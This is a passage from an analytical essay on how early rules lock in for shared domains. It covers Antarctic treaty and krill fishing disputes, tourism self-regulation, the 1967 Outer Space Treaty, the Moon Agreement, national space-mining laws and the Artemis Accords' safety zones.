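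A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued that limits on other pressures would give some of the penguins a better chance of surviving the warming that breaks up the ice, even if no Antarctic rule can stop that warming. The commentary also noted that willing states can share data, compile evidence and design protected areas without anyone else's consent.

The meeting still agreed on smaller matters, creating two specially protected areas and revising the management plans of thirteen others. But Canada, Belarus and Turkey remained without a vote, so the last state to gain one was still the Czech Republic, in 2014. Their failure to gain a vote weakens the parties' old reply to Malaysia that doing research was enough to get one.

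### Marine reserves and krill

A sister body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), manages fishing under a 1980 convention. Its 27 members, 26 states and the European Union, also decide by consensus. In 2009 they committed to a network of marine protected areas. They have created two, near the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and in the Ross Sea in 2016. The Ross Sea reserve covers 1.55 million square kilometres. Hong (2025) argues in *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* that it shows the consensus rule can produce ambitious results when interests align.

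The October 2026 session of CCAMLR, the commission that regulates Antarctic fishing, was the tenth in a row to end without a new reserve, Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. The main proposal, from Argentina and Chile, covered 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula. Fishing fleets want the krill there, small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat.

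Russia's fisheries research institute gave its reasons in *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*, an article in the Russian trade outlet Fishnews. The institute regards conservation as a pretext for closing traditional and potential fishing grounds. It argues that linking krill management to the Peninsula reserve has no legal or scientific basis and would push ships out of the most productive waters in the best months, January to April. Russia wants a single agreed procedure for creating and running reserves first.

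China's objections overlap with Russia's, but Hong found that China usually cites gaps in the data, measures it considers premature and an unfair sharing of burdens, while Russia more often treats restrictions as threats to its rights and to future access to resources. In 2023 China also complained that the two existing reserves were "not demonstrably contributing" to dealing with climate change.

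Most members answered that the commission's precautionary approach requires them to act despite gaps in knowledge. Daily Maverick's *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026), which is based on the commission's records, reports that these members called Russia's proposed conditions "unachievable barriers". The economic cost that Russia describes is real, since the Peninsula proposal overlaps the main krill grounds. But demanding firm proof before any closure is hard to reconcile with the precautionary approach.

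China proposed its own reserve in 2026, covering 127,000 square kilometres of the Cosmonauts Sea, off East Antarctica. It would allow krill fishing during part of every year, according to *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (Walters, 2026). Opponents of krill fishing say nobody catches krill there anyway. The reserve would also lapse after 20 years unless every member agreed to renew, amend or replace it.

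The expiry date matters because a krill rule that needed renewal lapsed in 2024. Since 1991 the commission has limited the krill catch in the Atlantic sector to 620,000 tonnes a year. In 2009 it added a second measure, which spread the catch across the region so that ships would not take it all from the same feeding grounds. China and Russia let this second measure lapse by withholding their agreement to renew it (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*).

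The catch limit needed no renewal, so it stayed in force although several fishing states wanted a higher one. Norway proposed an increase in 2026 but failed to get consensus, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026). A year earlier, Chile, Argentina, the European Union and others resisted an expansion of krill fishing in areas where predators feed, according to *CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing* (2025), a text from the conservation group WWF published by Marine Technology News.

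Because decisions require consensus, a rule without an end date stays in force when members cannot agree to change it, but a single member can end a rule that needs renewal by refusing to renew it. An early leader that wants a rule to last should therefore avoid expiry dates, even when a trial period would make the rule easier for others to accept.

Unlike the mining ban, the krill limit has also come under pressure. Catches rose from 125,826 tonnes in 2009 to the full 620,000 tonnes allowed in recent seasons, and the fishery had to close early in both 2025 and 2026, each time in August. The limit is about 11 percent of the 5.61 million tonnes that the commission's own rules treat as the allowable catch, so fleets could have taken much more krill without exceeding that figure. They stopped at the limit anyway, which is stronger evidence that the rule holds than decades of compliance with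 a limit that nobody was close to reaching.

Rivalry between China, Russia and the other parties does not explain every deadlock. In 2005 the consultative parties adopted an annex to the Madrid Protocol that makes polluters liable for environmental emergencies. All of them must approve it before it takes effect, and twenty years later it was still not in force. Russia approved it in 2013, but in 2025 Daily Maverick listed the United States, India, Brazil, Belgium and China among those that had not.

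The war between Russia and Ukraine has also strained the meetings. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) records Ukraine's protest that Russian authorities in occupied Crimea had imprisoned Leonid Pshenichnov, a biologist who had served on its delegation for decades, on charges related to that work. Ukraine raised the detention of a scientist again in Hiroshima, and Jiji Press reported that Russia disputed the claim. Both countries have kept their seats and still attend.

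### Tourism, which the founders did not provide for

Almost 120,000 people visited Antarctica in 2024–25. The founders wrote the treaty for government expeditions, and it has no rules specific to tourism. The treaty's freeze on territorial claims makes tourism harder to regulate, because no state has the accepted authority to issue entry permits, charge fees or police the beaches. Instead, each government regulates the operators and ships under its own jurisdiction. The Madrid Protocol requires an environmental assessment before a tour, as for other activities, but does not limit the number of visitors.

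Tour companies wrote most of the detailed rules for Antarctic tourism. Seven of them founded the International Association of Antarctica Tour Operators in 1991, and it now has more than 100 members. Members do not land passengers from ships carrying more than 500, and they put no more than 100 people ashore at a site at once. The consultative parties adopted the same limits in 2009, but the measure needed approval from every one of them and had still not taken effect more than a decade later.

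Members have practical reasons to comply, because the rules that restrain them come with the benefits of coordination. They share a schedule so that two ships do not arrive at the same bay, and a company that left would lose its place in it. Each company also sells trips to an empty landscape that careless competitors could spoil. But the association cannot bind operators that stay outside it, and it has little reason to limit total numbers, because its members want growth.

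Governments have moved slowly. In Hiroshima they discussed shorter seasons, closed areas and entry fees, according to Jiji Press' *La Conférence internationale sur l’Antarctique s’achève sur de nombreux désaccords*, then decided to keep working on a framework. ASOC's *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026), from a coalition of environmental groups, welcomed the progress but objected to relying on "largely voluntary guidelines" while the industry expands.

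National law can fill part of the gap, although an operator can look for a country with looser rules. A Chinese draft law would impose fines of up to 1 million yuan and a ten-year ban on permits for serious cases of unauthorised tourism, shipping or expeditions, according to Xinhua's *China mulls stronger Antarctic environmental protection in draft law* (2026).

Krill companies in the industry association have likewise kept out of voluntary restricted zones since 2019. The association told the news site Mongabay that the zones protect over 74,000 square kilometres of penguin feeding habitat. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reported the association's promise to continue after that year's talks failed, but the companies can withdraw it at any time.

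### Locked in or merely stalled

The freeze on territorial claims is the strongest example of a locked-in rule. Most of the states with a stake in sovereignty would have preferred another outcome, but each would lose more by reopening the question than by leaving it alone. Argentina and Britain, whose Antarctic claims overlap, went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, yet both stayed in the treaty and kept attending its meetings. The freeze also outlasted the Soviet Union, and China has kept to it since joining the treaty, even as its power has grown. Demilitarisation and the right of inspection have lasted through the same changes, although limited inspection makes compliance with them harder to verify.

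The mining ban has strong legal protection, but its durability is unproven because no one has yet found a deposit worth mining. The krill limit has held for less time but under more pressure, although ships are now allowed to take the whole catch from one place.

Penguin protection, new marine reserves, liability for accidents and binding tourism rules have stalled because the parties either cannot agree on a rule or have not all approved it, so no rule has locked in. Meanwhile, tour operators and fishing fleets are investing in ships and routes under the present arrangements, so each year they have more to lose from a stricter rule. If Rabitz is right about how industries organise themselves around early guidelines, the voluntary codes that companies wrote to fill a gap could become the hardest part of the Antarctic system to replace.

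## The 1967 Outer Space Treaty and the ban on owning the Moon

The diplomats who wrote the Antarctic Treaty had to work around seven territorial claims, but nobody had claimed any part of the Moon. A Soviet probe carrying the country's flag hit the Moon in 1959, but Moscow did not treat the impact as grounds for a claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban ownership outright. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only states then able to reach the Moon, wrote most of the text while each was trying to land people there first.

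### Why two rivals gave up the Moon before reaching it

In 1966 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew which of them would reach the Moon first. Suppose that owning the best landing sites is worth 10 to the state that arrives first, and that the other state loses 20 by being shut out. A state with an even chance of arriving first can then expect to lose 5 from a race for ownership, but would lose nothing under a ban. It should prefer the ban unless it thinks its chance of arriving first is above two-thirds. After the first landing, the winner would have much less reason to agree to a ban.

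American sources fit this reasoning. In *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), the historian Stephen Buono describes a State Department paper warning that claims in space would extend existing conflicts beyond the Earth and restrict access to the Moon and planets. The NASA lawyers Dembling and Arons (1967) recorded in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* that the negotiating delegations wanted rules in place before either side landed people.

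Both governments also had a more immediate reason to keep space free of owners. Satellites cross other countries, and a state that owned the space above its territory could refuse them passage. According to Terrill, President Eisenhower wanted free passage for reconnaissance satellites so they could warn the United States of a surprise attack. No government had objected when Sputnik, the first satellite, flew over its land in 1957, and by 1966 both rivals had military satellites in orbit. The treaty combined free passage, which works largely as a coordination rule, with the ban on ownership, which was a restraint rule.

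### From UN resolutions to a binding text

The UN General Assembly had already recommended most of the rules. In 1961 it declared that outer space and celestial bodies were free for all states to explore and not subject to national appropriation. In October 1963 it called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. That December it adopted a fuller Declaration of Legal Principles, which ruled out appropriation "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

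These resolutions were soft law, without the binding force of a treaty. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Assembly that the world would need a treaty governing the Moon within a few years. Less than two months later a Soviet probe, Luna 9, made the first soft landing on the Moon. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June.

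Goldberg later recalled that the two sides agreed on 80 percent of the substance when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July. Much of the wording came from the 1963 declaration. Dembling and Arons trace the articles on ownership, private activity, liability, consultation and the rescue of astronauts to particular paragraphs of the declaration, which some articles repeat nearly word for word. This fits Rabitz's theory that early soft law supplies the text of later hard law well, although here the soft law became hard law in three years, before any industry had grown up around the rules.

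The American draft covered only celestial bodies, and the Soviet draft covered all of space. Washington accepted the wider scope, which did not interfere with its plans. A dispute over ground stations for tracking spacecraft posed a greater threat to the talks. The Soviet Union wanted any country that hosted an American station to offer it the same facilities. Twelve delegations, including those of Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, backed the United States in opposing this. Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned that if the treaty included the Soviet demand, the two powers might be its only signatories.

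The Soviet Union gave up the demand, and the United States accepted conditions on visits to lunar bases. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty unanimously on 19 December 1966. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect on 10 October, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space Treaty* (1967).

### How far Antarctica was a precedent

Johnson's proposal drew on the Antarctic Treaty, and Dembling and Arons found provisions in both drafts that were "quite obviously based upon" it. The sentence that allows military personnel to do peaceful work on the Moon closely follows its Antarctic counterpart. The article on sharing information does too, and even includes the same qualification, "feasible and practicable".

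American officials disagreed about whether Antarctica was a precedent for space. The historian Ryan Musto found that the Defense Department resisted treating it as one. But Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, said in Senate testimony quoted by Dembling and Arons that the language on access to lunar stations came from the Antarctic Treaty, though he added that the treaty's inspection rules did not suit the Moon in every respect.

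The department was probably thinking of orbit. A precedent for banning all military activity from a domain would have threatened satellites the armed forces already relied on. The final treaty applied the Antarctic model to the Moon, where neither military had anything to lose, and only a small part of it to orbit.

### Ownership banned, sharing left vague

Article II provides that outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation". A state cannot gain title by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The delegates spent only a few minutes on the article because the two drafts were almost identical. The Soviet delegate explained that the ban covered national claims based on any human activity in space, but the Austrian and Australian delegates later complained that "appropriation" was vague.

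A state that builds a lunar base and occupies it for thirty years still owns the base under Article VIII, but the ground beneath it does not become the state's territory. Unlike an Antarctic station built before 1961, the base cannot support even a dormant claim. The treaty is less clear about who owns what the crew digs up. Article I leaves space free for "exploration and use", and most delegations seemed to accept the French view that use included exploitation, such as mining, but they did not settle who would own the ore. National laws later addressed that question.

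States without space programmes wanted to benefit from space activity as well as have access to space. The draft treaty's preamble promised that space activity would be for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development, and Brazil insisted on moving this promise into Article I, where it would bind the parties. Johnson wanted a formal right of free access to space, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes Brazil's clause as the concession needed for broad agreement to that right.

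The clause the latecomers had won changed little in practice, because the United States, as the early leader, decided what the wording required of it. American senators asked whether the clause would oblige the United States to share its communications satellites. Goldberg replied that the article stated general goals and that sharing any particular satellite would need a separate agreement. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the United States could still decide how to share the benefits of its space activities.

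Scholars disagree about how much say poorer states had. Brazil, India, Mexico, Sierra Leone and Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) were all on the 28-member drafting committee. Brazil changed the text, but India's proposal to ban conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones failed. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, therefore overstate the exclusion of developing states when they claim that the process "wholly shut out" developing and Indigenous nations. Still, *The exclusive making of space law* argues that exclusion affected the committee's membership, attendance and procedure as well as what it produced.

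### A strict rule for the Moon and a looser one for orbit

Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. This second rule does not cover orbit, so states can put spy satellites and conventional weapons in orbit without breaching the article.

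Several delegations asked why the drafters had left orbit out. Dembling and Arons write that both powers already had military satellites there, and that a ban would have drawn the talks into wider disarmament disputes. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the treaty would probably lead to more American military activity in space, because the United States would need satellites to check Soviet compliance.

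On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union carried out the first fully successful launch of a missile designed to enter orbit and drop a warhead before completing a circuit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department considered the weapon a clear violation of the treaty's nuclear ban. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that it was not, because it never made a full orbit and the tests carried no nuclear warheads. The Johnson administration preferred a narrow reading of the ban to a public quarrel over a weapon it considered inferior to ordinary missiles.

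Moscow ended the tests in 1971 because, according to a 1991 report by the Russian strategic forces cited by Buono, the United States had no effective missile defence for such a weapon to evade. Critics said from the start that the treaty mostly banned things neither side wanted. The *Chicago Tribune* saw nothing to gain from a military installation on the Moon. Orbiting bombs were also less accurate and more expensive than missiles on land or in submarines. Since neither side had much to gain from a breach, compliance shows little about how strong the rule is.

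Wheeler gave the best argument for having a rule anyway, which was that world opinion would exert "a restraining influence" on a state thinking of breaking it. If orbital bombs became attractive later, their supporters would have to overcome a ban that opponents no longer needed to negotiate.

### Companies under a government's supervision

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies too. The compromise, first written into the 1963 declaration, became Article VI. Companies may operate in space, but their government must authorise and continually supervise them and bear international responsibility for what they do.

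By 1966 the dispute was largely over. The American draft had no article on private space activity, and the United States readily accepted the Soviet one after changing "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities". Dembling and Arons concluded that the article required at least some licensing, and that a government could not leave private space activity unregulated even after it became commonplace. They had an example in the Communications Satellite Corporation, a private company that American federal agencies already regulated.

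A company that launches a satellite from Florida is not a party to the treaty, so another country cannot accuse it of a breach but can hold the United States responsible. This gives Washington a reason to attach conditions to the company's licence. The arrangement brought later entrants under the early rules without a new negotiation. Its weakness is that each government decides how closely to supervise its own companies, so companies may leave a strict country for a more lenient one.

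### Consultation without meetings

Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of others and to avoid harmful contamination of space and the Earth. A state must consult before proceeding if it has reason to believe its planned activity could cause harmful interference. Other states that fear such interference may also request consultation.

Article IX set no deadline and created no secretariat or regular meetings like those held under the Antarctic Treaty. Japan proposed that states report potentially harmful experiments to the UN Secretary-General in advance, but the Soviet Union did not want him to have a role in applying the treaty. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, whose legal subcommittee had drafted the text, has continued to meet but does not enforce the article. The International Trade Centre's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities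 of States* notes that the treaty has a consultation procedure but no provisions on enforcement.

The treaty had no specific rule on debris when China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007, or when an American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009. A duty to consult is useful when a state is unsure whether its plans will hurt others, but much less so when the state knows they will and goes ahead.

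### A right to visit stations that nobody has built

The United States proposed that lunar stations be open "at all times" to other states active on the Moon. The final Article XII opens stations, installations, equipment and spacecraft on celestial bodies to other parties "on a basis of reciprocity". A visitor must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting normal work.

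Antarctic inspectors face no such conditions. The Moon's environment explains some of the difference. Japan and Italy, which often supported the Americans, also wanted safety conditions. Goldberg told the Senate that an unexpected visit could endanger astronauts who depended on a limited oxygen supply. He also thought forbidden activity on the Moon would be very hard to hide for the foreseeable future.

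"Reciprocity" caused more concern. On one reading, if the Soviet Union never asked to visit American bases, it could refuse every American request. Goldberg rejected that reading, saying that a state could refuse visitors only from a country that had refused its visitors. He also insisted that advance notice did not give the host a veto. Delegates from countries with small space programmes or none wondered whether a state with no station could visit another state's. The article does not define reciprocity, so its meaning would depend on how the first states with lunar bases behaved.

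The Article XII right to visit other countries' stations on the Moon has gone almost unused, mainly because no country has built a permanent base there. Only American astronauts have walked on the Moon, between 1969 and 1972. Antarctica, by contrast, already had stations to inspect. The activity that rivals most wanted to check was in orbit, where Article XII does not apply. India suggested extending the visits to platforms in space, but the other delegations did not take this up.

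### Equatorial states claim an orbit

In December 1976 a group of equatorial states including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya issued the Bogotá Declaration, in which they claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, moves with the Earth's rotation and so stays over the same place. This makes the orbit valuable for communications, but its room is limited.

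The equatorial states argued that Article II did not defeat their claim because the orbit depended on the Earth's gravity and was therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. They also pointed out that the treaty did not define where outer space began, and complained that industrial powers had drafted it to their own advantage when developing countries lacked scientific advice.

The omission was real, but it gave the claim little support. Satellites in much lower orbits had been crossing over national territory without permission since 1957, so it was hard to argue that space began above 36,000 kilometres. The space powers rejected the claim, and satellites continued to enter the orbit without the consent of the states below. Operators obtain positions by filing with the International Telecommunication Union.

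In 1966 the countries that hosted tracking stations had successfully resisted a superpower, because spacecraft operators needed their land. The equatorial states of 1976 had nothing comparable to withhold, because operators needed nothing from the countries beneath their satellites. None of these states could launch a satellite into geostationary orbit or remove one already there. Their complaint about who had written the rules had some merit, but existing users could ignore it without losing anything.

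### The Moon Agreement of 1979

The campaign for a new lunar treaty had much wider support. The Soviet Union introduced a draft in 1971, according to Dula, and the UN space committee approved a compromise text on 3 July 1979. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously that December. In *Governing the Moon*, Buono calls the lawyer Aldo Armando Cocca its most important author.

The 1967 treaty called the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind". The Moon Agreement went further and declared the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 11 called for equitable sharing of the benefits and committed the parties to set up an international regime once exploitation was about to become feasible. It also barred states, companies and individuals from owning resources "in place", which left room to argue that someone could own a rock after removing it.

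American opponents focused on the missing details. Art Dula, a Houston lawyer, argued that free enterprise could not make significant investments under such terms. The L-5 Society, an American group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against the agreement. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* quoted an annoyed State Department aide who insisted that "you'll still be able to make a buck off the moon". Christol argued that the agreement placed no moratorium on exploitation and would provide an orderly process for it, which would serve the American national interest.

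Both sides were guessing about a regime that nobody had designed. The objection about investment was reasonable, because a company deciding whether to build mining equipment could not know what share it would owe or who would set it. But the agreement did not ban mining, and the first states able to mine could have shaped the regime by joining early.

The Moon Agreement took effect in 1984 among a small group of states. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join, so it did not bind the states most likely to exploit the Moon. A vote in the General Assembly had not bound governments, but ratification would have limited what they could do. The leading space powers had no formal veto over the agreement, but they could make it largely irrelevant by declining to join.

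The two challenges failed for different reasons. The equatorial states tried to take a freedom away from existing users, who kept using it. The supporters of the Moon Agreement followed the accepted procedure and won every vote, but still needed the consent of states that already had what they wanted under the older treaty. The leading powers could protect the 1967 rules from both challenges without winning agreement on what those rules allowed a lunar miner to do.

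### The case that Cold War rules no longer work

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan argue that the space institutions of the Cold War no longer serve their intended functions. The negotiators of 1967 wrote for a world with two launching states, but five countries have now landed craft on the Moon. Companies carry out much of the activity in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan believe the United States, which accounted for more than half of launches to low orbit in 2025, is ceding its supervisory duties under Article VI to those companies. The treaty has no body that can settle disputes, and governments increasingly make agreements outside it.

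They also argue that the rules favour whoever arrives first. A state cannot own a site near the Moon's south pole, for example, but once its equipment is running there, later arrivals must avoid interfering with it. A second state that wanted the same spot would have to look elsewhere, despite having an equal legal right to use it. This is a serious weakness in a ban on ownership, because a state could gain many of the benefits of territory by occupying a site without claiming it.

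Other parts of their case are weaker. They suggest that major powers may already have nuclear weapons in space, but admit that this is speculative. They also concede that the treaty "remains our best option to date".

In *Lessons from history*, an essay for people who work on AI policy, Harding (2020) considers the treaty's limited scope a strength, because negotiators who did not try to foresee everything had a common framework in place before the first landing. She accepts that the framework will probably not last, and says that it does not account for private companies. Article VI does account for them, although its drafters did not foresee companies with more launch capacity than most governments.

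Harding's argument is persuasive for 1967, because waiting for a complete treaty could have left the Moon open to claims at the first landing. It answers the complaint about enforcement less well, because later additions to a framework depend on the leading powers' agreement. Those powers agreed to additions on rescue, liability and the registration of spacecraft between 1968 and 1975, but later stayed out of the Moon Agreement.

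Latecomers have nevertheless accepted the original terms. The treaty bound about 80 states in 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Moon Treaty*, and Barentine and Venkatesan count 118 now. China and India joined in the 1980s, and neither has claimed lunar territory since becoming able to land there. Article XVI lets any party leave on one year's notice, which is far easier than leaving the Antarctic Treaty, yet no major space power has left. Leaving would free a state from the ban on claiming the Moon, but it would also put in doubt the free passage its own satellites depend on.

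## Moon resources: reinterpreting an early rule through national law and the Artemis Accords

The Outer Space Treaty left open who owns material dug out of the Moon. Fortune (2020) pointed out this gap when NASA offered to buy lunar soil. The gap had no practical effect in 1967, but it matters now because the United States and China both plan to work near the Moon's south pole, where there may be water ice that crews could drink or turn into rocket fuel.

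Since 2015 the United States has tried to settle the question without amending the treaty. Under customary rules codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' later practice helps to determine what a treaty means if that practice shows they agree on the meaning. A state can therefore change what a rule means in practice by acting on its own reading and persuading others to do the same. Open objections from other parties weaken this effect because the practice then no longer shows agreement.

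### Four countries allow companies to own what they mine

In November 2015 Congress gave American citizens the right to own, transport, use and sell any space resource they obtain through commercial recovery. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, defines a space resource as a non-living resource found in place in outer space, including water and minerals. Mining companies must operate under federal authorisation and supervision, as the 1967 treaty requires for all private activity in space.

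The right applies only as far as American international obligations allow, so the statute gives a mining company no right to lunar ice if the treaty forbids private ownership of it. The statute's main international effect was to state publicly the United States' view that the treaty permits such ownership.

Critics dispute that reading. An article in The Space Review argued that the treaty makes each government responsible for its companies, so a ban on appropriation by states must cover companies too. Another article there objected that land is also non-living, so the American definition of a resource is wide enough to include it. The second objection is weaker, because the right covers only resources that someone has "obtained", and it is hard to see how a company could obtain ground without moving it.

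Jim Bridenstine, NASA's administrator in 2020, compared lunar mining to fishing, and said that Americans could use the Moon's resources "just like we can extract and utilize tuna from the ocean", as SpaceNews reported. A crew owns the fish it catches even though no state owns the high seas. On this view, the treaty's ban protects places, and ice that has been mined is no longer part of a place. The comparison works less well for the mine itself, because a fishing boat moves on and the stock can recover, while a lunar mine may occupy one spot for years and use up everything there.

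Luxembourg followed in 2017. Article 1 of its law, published by the Luxembourg Space Agency as *Law of July 20th 2017* (2017), reads in full, "Space resources are capable of being owned." The Space Review's *Luxembourg’s law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship* translated the last word as "appropriated", the verb form of the term used in the treaty's ban. It also reported that the government had to amend an earlier draft after negative advice from the country's Council of State. An operator must have its registered office and central administration in Luxembourg. Mining without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison.

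Japan's law, the *Act on the Promotion of Business Activities for Exploring and Developing Space* (Japanese Law Translation, 2021), has more safeguards for other countries. A company owns what it mines once it takes possession of it with the intention of owning it, provided it follows a plan that the government has approved. The government must publish the place, methods and duration of the work, although it may withhold details whose release would unjustly harm the company. The law also must not unjustly harm other states' freedom to explore and use space.

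SpaceNews described an early law in the United Arab Emirates, like Luxembourg's, as modelled on the American one. The UAE's current rules, *Cabinet Resolution No. (204) of 2025 Regarding the Space Resources Regulations* (2025), also recognise property in extracted material. They go further by letting the national space agency record where the country's operators are working and determine "priority rights at the national level". If two Emirati companies wanted the same deposit, the agency could decide which had the better right to it. The decision would not bind a Japanese company, but it would apply to a deposit still in the ground, so the winner's right would be closer to a right over a place than ownership of ice that has already been extracted.

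### Buying soil to create a precedent

In September 2020 NASA offered to buy between 50 and 500 grams of lunar soil or rock, because a completed sale is stronger evidence of practice than a law alone. A company had to collect the sample and send NASA pictures and the location. NASA would then take ownership of the material where it lay and decide later whether to fetch it. Bridenstine said the aim was to make sure there was a "norm of behavior" under which companies could extract resources in compliance with the treaty.

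In December NASA signed four contracts worth $25,001 in total. Lunar Outpost of Colorado bid $1, the Japanese company ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary bid $5,000 each, and Masten Space Systems of California bid $15,000. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Picks U.S., Japanese Companies for Lunar Soil Collection*, each company would receive 10 percent in advance, which was 10 cents for Lunar Outpost.

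The payments were small, but their size did not matter to the legal purpose. If ispace's subsidiary sold lunar soil to NASA, a company supervised by Luxembourg and a US government agency would both have treated a piece of the Moon as property. NASA wanted the transfers completed by 2024, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA To Buy Lunar Resources From Private Companies*.

In March 2025 a lander carrying Lunar Outpost's rover came down inside a crater on the Moon, and the rover could not leave the lander. The Durango Herald reported that the rover would have completed the first sale of space resources. Three months later ispace lost contact with a lander that was due to collect two samples for NASA, Space Daily reported.

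Even a successful sale would have had limited weight as a precedent. The buyer and all the sellers came from countries that already accepted the American reading, so their agreement was little evidence of what the treaty's other parties thought. A sale would carry more weight if a government that rejected the reading learned of the sale and chose not to protest.

### What the Artemis Accords add

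In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order stating that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. The order directed the State Department to seek joint statements and agreements with other governments in support of resource recovery. It also directed the department to object whenever anyone treated the 1979 Moon Agreement as customary law. The agreement was the main alternative to the US reading, and as customary law it could bind states that had never joined it.

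The Artemis Accords, named after NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, came out of this effort. NASA and the State Department wrote them with seven other governments: Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All eight countries signed on 13 October 2020.

In Section 10 of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), the signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under the 1967 treaty. "Inherently" leaves room for exceptions. Mining ice is not automatically a breach, but a state could still breach the treaty by using its mine to keep everyone else out of a region. The signatories also promise to tell the UN Secretary-General and the public about their extraction.

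Section 11 defines a safety zone as the area in which a state gives notice of its activities and coordinates with others to avoid harmful interference. The zone should cover the area where normal operations or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference". Its size must be based on accepted scientific and engineering principles, and it must end when the operation ends. Other signatories promise to give notice and coordinate before they work inside the zone. The state that sets it up promises to respect free access to all areas of the Moon.

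The drafters' case for these zones, set out in a 2020 presentation hosted by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, is that the zones put into practice Article IX of the 1967 treaty, on due regard and consultation. Article IX does leave a gap for them to fill, because it gives a state no routine way to find out that another country is about to land beside its equipment.

### When a safety zone becomes a claim

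The Accords give no sizes for safety zones, so the figures in this example are invented. State A finds ice under 10 square kilometres of a roughly circular crater floor near the south pole and puts a drill in the middle. Its engineers calculate that another machine could disturb the drill from up to 200 metres away, and that a landing spacecraft's exhaust could blow damaging dust onto it from up to 2 kilometres away.

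A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 0.13 square kilometres, or 1 percent of the deposit, while one with a radius of 2 kilometres covers 12.6 square kilometres, more than the entire deposit. The choice of which danger to plan for therefore determines whether anyone else can reach the ice.

State B, another signatory, now wants to drill 1 kilometre from A's drill. It notifies A, as the Accords require. If A's larger zone restricts only landings, B can land 2.5 kilometres away, drive in and drill, and the two states share the deposit. If A insists that all activity inside the larger zone is harmful interference, B cannot work on any part of the ice without a dispute. The Accords require B to coordinate with A but not to obtain A's consent, and they do not appoint anyone to settle a disagreement.

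The time limit may not help B either. Suppose the deposit holds 100,000 tonnes of recoverable ice and A extracts 5,000 tonnes a year. A's zone would end when the operation ceased after twenty years, but by then there would be no ice left. A would have had the benefit of owning the deposit without claiming any land or violating the text of the Accords.

A buffer becomes a claim in practice when it keeps out visitors who would do no damage. One test is whether A would have drawn the same zone if there were no ice under it. A zone that restricts landings would pass, because exhaust endangers a drill whether or not there is ice below. A zone would fail if it barred slow-moving rovers from the far side of the deposit, or if A kept it in place around a drill it had switched off. Under Section 11, B can ask A for the basis of the zone, but A may limit its answer according to its own national rules.

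If B were China, which has not signed the Accords, it would owe A due regard under the 1967 treaty but would have no duty to recognise the zone. The Accords apply to civil space agencies and to entities acting on a government's behalf, so a mining company working on its own account would be bound only by the terms of its national licence.

### What 77 governments have signed

The Artemis Accords grew from 8 signatories in October 2020 to 43 by June 2024. Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October 2026, as Shaw reported in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026). Eighteen of the 77 joined in 2026. In September 2026, when the Accords had 76 signatories, NASA calculated that nearly two-thirds of the countries that had signed the Outer Space Treaty had also signed the Accords.

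The Accords are soft law. Their text describes them as a political commitment, and they are not eligible for registration as a treaty under the UN Charter. Besides the provisions on resources and interference, signatories commit to exploring peacefully and openly, helping in emergencies, sharing scientific data, making equipment compatible, protecting historic sites and limiting debris. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes that a government can sign without having or wanting a space programme.

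Most signatories lose little by accepting the resource provision, because they have no means of mining the Moon. They mainly give up the argument that extraction is unlawful in itself. The United States needs other governments to drop that argument, since under the rules of interpretation a statement by Mauritius about the treaty's meaning counts, as does one by Japan. In return, NASA has invited every signatory to contribute payloads, experiments and small satellites to the base it plans to build on the Moon. An early leader with a popular project can thus offer other countries a part in it in exchange for support on a legal question.

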